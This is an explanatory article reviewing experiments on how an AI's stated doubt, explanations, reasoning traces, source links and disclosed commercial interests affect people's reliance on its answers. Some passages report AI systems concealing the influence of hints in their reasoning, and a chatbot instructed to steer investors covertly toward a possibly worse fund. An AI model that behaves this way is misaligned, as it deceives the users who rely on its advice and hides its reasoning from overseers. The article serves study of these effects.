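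Microsoft's design guidance now lists having a model express doubt in the first person as a way to reduce over-reliance. Microsoft also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

### When doubt is informative

If people cannot check an AI's answers, its expressions of doubt help them only if it expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and expresses doubt about 25. The user rejects those 25 and follows the rest. In one version, the AI expresses doubt about 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. In the other, it expresses doubt about 25 answers at random, on average 5 wrong and 20 right.

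| | Informative doubt | Random doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted answers that are wrong | 15 of 25 (60%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Other answers that are wrong | 5 of 75 (7%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Right advice followed | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 5 of 20 (25%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Discrimination | 62.5 points | 0 points |

Both versions sound equally modest, and a user who never learns the right answers could not tell them apart.

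Rejecting an answer is only useful if the user can find a better one. A user who can answer 60% of the doubted questions alone ends up with 85 right answers when the doubt is informative and 75 when it is random, compared with 80 from following the AI every time. When the doubt is informative, the AI is right on 40% of the doubted questions, so the user gains by answering them alone if they can get more than 40% right. That threshold rises to 80% when the doubt is random.

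Confidence that is well calibrated on average may still be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers check this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, informative doubt has an AUC of 0.81 and random doubt has 0.5.

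### Well-placed and badly placed doubt

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of doubt matters. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 pieces that the person cannot see. The researchers showed 210 people recorded conversations and asked whether they would accept the AI's moves. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Different groups saw different versions of the AI's messages:

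| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Added description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with doubt only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

The researchers used the correct answers to add messages of doubt only to wrong moves, and they did this for about half of the AI's mistakes. People who saw these messages judged the moves about as well as another group who could see the board.

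For the last version, the researchers asked the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added doubt when the probabilities were spread over many pieces. Wrong moves received 69% of these doubts, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so the doubt was close to random. Discrimination was significantly worse than when the same wording appeared only on wrong moves. It was also lower than with the description alone, though that difference could be due to chance. People accepted 49% of the right moves that came with doubt, compared with 87% among people who saw only the description.

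No real AI could place expressions of doubt as accurately as the researchers did, because it would need to know the right answers. Participants also only said what they would do, and they could not question a live partner. Still, the experiment shows that whether the same words help can depend on where they appear.

### What people infer from a model's wording

A model's ordinary answers may not convey its uncertainty, even when the model has useful information about it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

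The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Their internal probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. People generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Some ratings were of bare statements of about nine words, and others were of explanations that were typically 64 to 115 words long. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether they were correct, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. People seem to have taken length as a sign of accuracy.

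Wording also strongly affected how often people relied on an answer. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's".

Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This is good evidence that honest wording can improve trust, although the researchers selected these ratings after the experiment instead of giving one group matched answers throughout.

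However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across these experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Newer models can state their confidence fairly well when someone asks for it, but they differ widely. To measure this, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

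(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while a wrong answer given with 30% confidence adds only 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Developers have since released newer models.

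The Brier score rewards both accuracy and good judgment of one's own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its lower score means that its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The test may make this look easier than it usually is, because a quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

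Ordinary factual questions are a harder test. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier results and finds that AUCs mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, which is useful but far from perfect. In one illustration, a model with well-calibrated confidence gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

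It is not clear whether models express uncertainty better in words or in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. But *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that a model could learn to express its uncertainty about equally well in either format, so training may matter more than format. Training can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to express uncertainty stated low confidence when it made most of its errors.

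These results come from models that researchers had prompted or trained to state their confidence. In ordinary use, models rarely express doubt. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, each expressed general doubt less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 asked for clarification most often, after 16.7% of instructions when given images of the pieces. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) also reported in May that AI tools were still presenting inaccurate answers in very confident language.

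### Whether people can use percentages

Expressing uncertainty as a number has not clearly helped people make better decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted Kim and colleagues' medical experiment and ran it with 192 new participants. The AI, GPT-4o-mini, was again right on four of eight questions. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The other groups saw scores for either the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

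None of the scores improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. Scores for each word raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw a single score for the whole answer agreed with about 77% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, compared with about 82% and 50% for people who saw no score. This would mean the single score made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the groups did not differ significantly in this respect.

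Scores for each reasoning step also made people check less. With the scores, people clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without them, and searched the web less often. First-person doubt seemed to have the opposite effect. Perhaps the detailed breakdown made people think someone had already done the checking.

The quality of the scores may explain the lack of benefit. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of existing methods. People may also respond only slightly to how certain an AI appears. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining where the uncertainty came from made no difference.

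People can learn to interpret an AI's misleading confidence percentages if they find out whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 AI predictions about which colour of moving dots was most common. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants saw after each judgment whether they had been correct.

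| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people coped with an overconfident AI as well as with the standard one, having learned to treat a confidence of, say, 70% as a bad sign. They could learn this because the AI was still more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. When the researchers reversed this, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

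The scores in this experiment were much more informative than those of real models, since a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the predictions correctly. Chatbot users also rarely get such quick and reliable feedback, and someone who asks about a medicine may never discover that the answer was wrong.

### Wrong advice without doubt

People may stop admitting that they are unsure when an AI expresses no doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong.

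In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and only 9.2% with it. So besides guessing on questions they would otherwise have declined, some people must have given up right answers that they would have reached alone. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

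Money helped a little. In some groups, participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth experiment, the researchers reminded them of this before every question:

| With money at stake | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% |

The same incentives had raised accuracy from 11% to 16% among people with access to the AI, and had made them consult it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people could use their own judgment but were less willing to when an answer was available. The results were similar in the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as in many search engines.

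An AI that is nearly always wrong is an extreme case. If it were usually right, answering more questions would often be sensible. Newer models also did better on most of these questions, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives. None of the experiments included a group that saw the same wrong answers with a statement of doubt, so it is unknown how much an honest "I'm not sure" from the AI would increase people's willingness to say "I don't know".

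## Showing the reasoning behind an answer

An AI that expresses no doubt can still show how it reached its answer, which gives people a chance to find any mistakes themselves. The transparency explanation in the calorie study showed this reasoning, but it didn't make trust noticeably higher or more appropriate.

An early experiment had already found that more transparency does not always increase trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people on an online course who graded each other's essays, with an algorithm correcting for harsh or lenient graders. Among learners whose grade was clearly lower than the one they had given themselves, trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6, averaged 3.02 for those who saw only the grade, 3.72 for those who also read how the algorithm worked, and 2.77 for those who saw the individual grades and corrections as well. The amount of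 detail made no significant difference for learners who got roughly the grade they expected. Kizilcec measured trust only through these ratings.

### Written explanations compared with probabilities

More recent experiments also measured decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with other kinds of help. The participants, university students with scientific or technical backgrounds, earned ten shekels for each right answer.

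In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the panel that completed a pattern. They answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the answer of DCNet, a network built for such puzzles.

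| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanation also didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes, since they were right about 34% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after reading it. However, they had already answered twice by then and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

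The second experiment avoided this problem by asking for a single answer. In five groups of 20, 100 students each solved ten difficult puzzles. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another.

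The researchers also measured error recovery, which is how often people found the right answer when the AI was wrong. Recovery is harder than rejecting wrong advice, because it also requires choosing the right answer. The recovery rate was 16.2% with written explanations (13 of 80 cases) and 37.5% with probabilities (30 of 80). When the AI was right, people agreed with it 84.2% of the time with written explanations and 75.8% with probabilities.

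The difference in recovery across the four AI groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .055). If the kind of help made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The groups were also judging different AIs, a problem that more participants would not solve. Claude's answers came with written explanations, and DCNet's came with probabilities. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on six. The AI's wrong answers may therefore have been easier to spot in one group than in another.

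The third experiment gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on six of the ten. The expert explanations came from an earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which explanations were no more useful than showing the AI's confidence.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Final answers right |
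|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanations were significantly more accurate than those given any other kind of help, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Blind trust cannot explain this, because recovery was also highest in this group. The recovery result is a little less secure than the accuracy result, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, and one is probably a copying error.

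Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations did so well here because a written explanation suits a verbal question better than a visual puzzle, though they acknowledge that the task, the AI and the explanations all changed between experiments. The prompt may also have helped, because it asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about each of the four options, so people could compare the case for the AI's choice with what it had written about the others. The probabilities were less useful because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

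### What the revision changed

The first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, drew much stronger conclusions. In its abstract, Cohen and colleagues wrote that explanations of the visual puzzles "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, and that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers posted a revision on 18 August that dropped this title and reported the p-value of .055.

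Both versions report recovery rates of 16.2% and 37.5%, but the revised paper no longer presents them as proof that explanations hide an AI's mistakes. It concludes that the best kind of help depends on the task. It still reports that explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy, although this finding comes from only 27 people.

The revision also weakens a claim about automation. The researchers had calculated that a program could have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5% by accepting the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise keeping the person's answer. Most of the gain would have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers. Nobody used such a program, so the current version presents the figure only as a benchmark. It still suggests that people did not fully use the helpful information in the probabilities.

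The original abstract also claimed that ratings of trust and clarity poorly predict performance. The two larger experiments offer little support for this. Probabilities received the highest ratings for the visual puzzles, and the AI's explanations did for the LSAT questions. In both cases, the group that gave the highest ratings was also the most accurate.

### When people can check an explanation

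*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than solving the problem alone.

Their example of a checkable explanation is a maze. The question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes and highlights one. Suppose that searching the maze yourself takes 120 seconds, while following the highlighted path takes 15. If the path is unbroken, you have your answer, and if it crosses a wall, you search the maze yourself. Let s be the time needed to solve the maze alone, c the time needed to check the path, and p the chance that the path is valid. On average, checking first takes

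c + (1 − p) × s.

Checking the AI's path first, and solving the maze alone only if the path is invalid, is quicker on average than always solving it alone if c is less than p × s. Here c is the time it takes to check a path, p is the share of the AI's paths that are valid, and s is the time it takes to solve the maze alone. Suppose c is 15 seconds and s is 120 seconds. If 75% of the AI's paths are valid, checking first takes an average of 15 + 30 = 45 seconds. If only 10% are valid, it takes 15 + 108 = 123 seconds, and you might as well ignore the AI.

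Even an unreliable AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 50% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations let the person recognise every right answer it gives, the person can accept those answers and classify the other 90% of images alone, getting half of them right. The person's overall accuracy then rises to 55%.

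But even mazes are only partly checkable. If the AI says there is no way through, it cannot prove this by showing a path that crosses a wall, because another path might not.

Fok and Weld illustrate an uncheckable explanation with a film review that an AI has wrongly labelled positive. The AI highlights the words that most influenced it, including praise for the special effects and the theme. These words are positive, and the highlights may accurately show what the AI responded to. But the review goes on to criticise the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will have what seems like a good reason to accept the wrong label. The reader can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

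To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. People with the AI did better than either alone in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when shown just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and how easily someone can check an explanation is a matter of degree.

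The LSAT results are difficult for the theory to explain. Fok and Weld had listed written explanations of logic questions as uncheckable, yet such explanations clearly helped the students in the third experiment. They may have helped because ChatGPT commented on every option. Fok and Weld make a similar prediction about a task in which people must decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. They expect that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, but showing the shortest path to each exit would.

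People also have to make the effort to check the AI's advice. SmarterArticles describes five maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which over-reliance changed with how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that explanations drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Participants liked the explanations but accepted the AI's advice about as often as without them. They seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan.

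Explanations can do harm if people accept them without checking. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The used-car experiment found a similar increase in agreement with both right and wrong advice. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports an experiment on screening entries to a social impact competition. The AI's recommendations improved decisions, but adding written explanations only made evaluators follow the recommendations more.

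### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources can also make an answer checkable. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI. Half the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

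| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Without explanations or sources, people followed the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones. This was because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, and this difference was significant.

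Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but did not click. People who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources in this experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas AI systems sometimes cite pages that do not support their claims or do not exist.

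Some of the AI's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. Even though one division is enough to notice this, people still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it did not.

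The researchers found these unplanned contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers, so some of the difference could come from the three questions themselves. But the result suggests a risk in making explanations more polished, because people lose a useful warning if an AI removes contradictions from its explanations without correcting its answers.

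### Reasoning traces

Many recent language models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some developers show users the whole trace, while the largest American developers usually show a summary. A trace seems to offer more to check than a short explanation, but checking it takes longer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning traces help people who cannot solve the problem themselves. They showed 125 people eight questions each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely work out the answers. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned $0.25 each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

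| Shown with the answer | Who wrote the text | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | The same model, before answering | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | Another model, afterwards | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | Another model, afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
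| Arguments for and against | Another model, afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that the full trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did, although the paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation helped. The two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while the full trace increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Two-sided explanations may therefore be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful. However, with 25 people in each group, all the differences in how well people told right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance.

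People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged answers correctly more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7% of cases) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). Most of the answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning sign, like the contradictions.

A larger experiment found no benefit from reasoning traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people answer ten LSAT-style questions with help from an AI that got five of them right.

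| Shown | Right answers out of 10 | Own estimate of right answers | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary of the trace and the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace before the answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison because both groups used GPT-5. The summary increased trust but not the number of right answers. People with the full trace did significantly worse, but they used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see its answer. The researchers had chosen questions on which both models scored five out of ten, but participants could also ask the AI further questions, and the two models may not have answered those equally well. The lower score may therefore have little to do with seeing the full trace.

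Summaries did not help here, which is surprising because explanations helped so much on the LSAT questions in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. That experiment had only 20 people in each group, compared with more than 180 here, so its effect may be an overestimate. Its explanations also covered every option, whereas a summary describes how the AI reached its answer.

### Whether the reasoning shown is the real reasoning

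Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from how convincing an explanation sounds and whether it helps people decide. Many of the explanations in these experiments were not faithful. Kim and colleagues produced theirs by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, whether or not that answer was correct. Yet in an earlier part of the study, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses showed, at least partly, how it had reached its answers.

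In the entrance exam experiment, only the full trace came from the model's own work on the problem. Yet in 56.5% of cases participants said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument that another model had written afterwards. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people also rated DeepSeek R1's traces as harder to follow and less faithful than summaries or explanations written afterwards.

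Even a model's own reasoning trace may leave out part of its reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models, which processed the hints as part of their own reasoning. The hints reliably changed the models' answers across 45,000 samples, so traces are not just explanations made up afterwards. But when the researchers asked about the hints, the models' replies systematically concealed the hints' influence. The paper also cites earlier work in which models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their traces.

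Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer matters less than whether people can check it. A valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, even if the AI guessed the answer and drew the path later. Faithfulness matters more when the question is about the AI itself. A recruiter who wants to know whether an AI used a candidate's gender cannot find out from a convincing account of the candidate's qualifications, even if every statement in it is true.

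## Disclosing that someone profits from the advice

An AI can describe its reasoning accurately and still leave out that someone earns money if the user follows its advice. This happens outside the laboratory too, now that companies sell advertising in chatbots. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Chatbots can also make a recommendation sound like a personal preference. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit using real shopping questions, in which ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini.

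Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on professionals' conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. People who know about the conflict are supposed to discount the advice. But discounting helps them only if they discount wrong advice more than right advice, or if most of the advice is wrong.

### Choosing between two index funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested disclosure with advice that was right for some people and wrong for others. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. They decided how much to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. After fixing this amount, they chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented share index and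 differed only in their fees:

| Provider | Fee on each contribution | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 units | 9% |
| B | 6 units | 3% |

Each provider is cheaper on one of the two fees, so the choice looks like a trade-off. In fact, one provider is always better for a given contribution. If an investor contributes x units per period, the final payout from the fund is

(x − contribution fee) × (1 − final fee) × G,

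where G is what an investor would have at the end, before the final fee, from investing one unit in every period. G depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers and cannot change which of them pays more.

| Contribution | Provider A, before multiplying by G | Provider B, before multiplying by G |
|---|---|---|
| 45 units | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13 | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83 |
| 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 |

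The two payouts were equal at a contribution of about 66.7 units. Investors could only contribute whole units, so A was better up to 66 and B from 67. The right answer didn't depend on luck or on how much risk an investor was willing to take, which is rare in financial advice.

In the main part of the experiment, 300 investors chose without advice and three groups of 600 had an adviser:

- **A neutral chatbot.** GPT-5 mini knew the investor's contribution and both sets of fees. The researchers instructed it to steer the investor subtly towards one provider, which they picked at random, and never to mention that it was committed to that provider.
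- **A bank's chatbot.** This was the same model with the same task, but the researchers presented it as the investor's bank's adviser. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider.
- **A human adviser.** This was another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider.

Investors advised by a bank's chatbot or by a person knew that the other participant's bonus depended on what the investor chose. In a smaller, exploratory group, 200 investors had human advisers who said they worked in financial advice.

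When the researchers asked the model to identify the better provider, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time, so its wrong advice was not due to a lack of ability.

### How far the advisers moved choices

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each adviser, with the change from 63.7% in brackets. The last column, the difference between the two promotion conditions, measures how strongly the adviser influenced choices.

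| Adviser | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% (+23.5) | 34.4% (−29.3) | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% (+26.3) | 35.2% (−28.5) | 54.8 points |
| Paid lay adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% (+16.4) | 48.8% (−14.9) | 31.3 points |
| Paid professional, interest disclosed | 82.2% (+18.5) | 38.4% (−25.3) | 43.8 points |

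Greubel and colleagues had predicted that investors would be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot whichever fund it promoted, but they found no sign of this. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the share of investors who chose the better fund was 2.8 percentage points higher when the bank's chatbot promoted that fund and 0.8 points higher when it promoted the worse one. Neither difference was significant.

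The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the bank version runs from about 7 points fewer good choices to 9 points more. Even a 9-point improvement would have left most of the harm from the chatbot's advice in place. The researchers also ran the versions on different days, so the groups differed somewhat, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

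Investors were not good at telling the chatbot's right advice from its wrong advice. They followed the neutral chatbot 87.2% of the time when it was right and 65.6% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 21.6 points. The gap was 25.2 points with the bank's chatbot, but that difference could easily be chance. Choices made without any advice would have matched right advice 63.7% of the time and wrong advice 36.3% of the time, a gap of 27.4 points. Investors seem to have sorted good advice from bad using what they already understood about the fees, and talking to the chatbot did not improve their ability to do so.

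The chatbot affected small and large contributors differently:

| Share choosing the better fund | Up to 66 units (A better) | 67 units or more (B better) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 28.1% | 87.7% |
| Neutral chatbot, better fund promoted | 74.4% | 95.0% |
| Bank's chatbot, better fund promoted | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| Neutral chatbot, worse fund promoted | 15.8% | 48.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, worse fund promoted | 18.9% | 47.9% |

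Small contributors did much worse than chance on their own. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people looked only at the percentage fee, which resembles the expense ratio that real funds advertise. That leads to provider B, which is wrong for small contributions but right for large ones. The large contributors also had somewhat better financial knowledge, but this shortcut probably explains part of their 87.7%. The chatbots still persuaded many of them to abandon a right answer, and disclosing the bank's interest did not prevent this.

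### Why the chatbots were more persuasive than people

The chatbots moved choices significantly further than the lay advisers did, in both directions. Longer conversations don't explain the difference, since most investors sent only one message to either kind of adviser. GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive each conversation was, without being told who the adviser was. The chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.7. A chatbot could also promote either fund without lying, because each was cheaper on one fee.

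However, people do not always follow a chatbot more than a person. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ, possibly because people often know which causes they care about, whereas few can quickly compare two fee structures.

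The index fund experiment also could not test whether disclosure works better for human advisers than for AI advisers. Every investor with a human adviser knew about the bonus, so there was no group unaware of it to compare them with.

### What the disclosure left out

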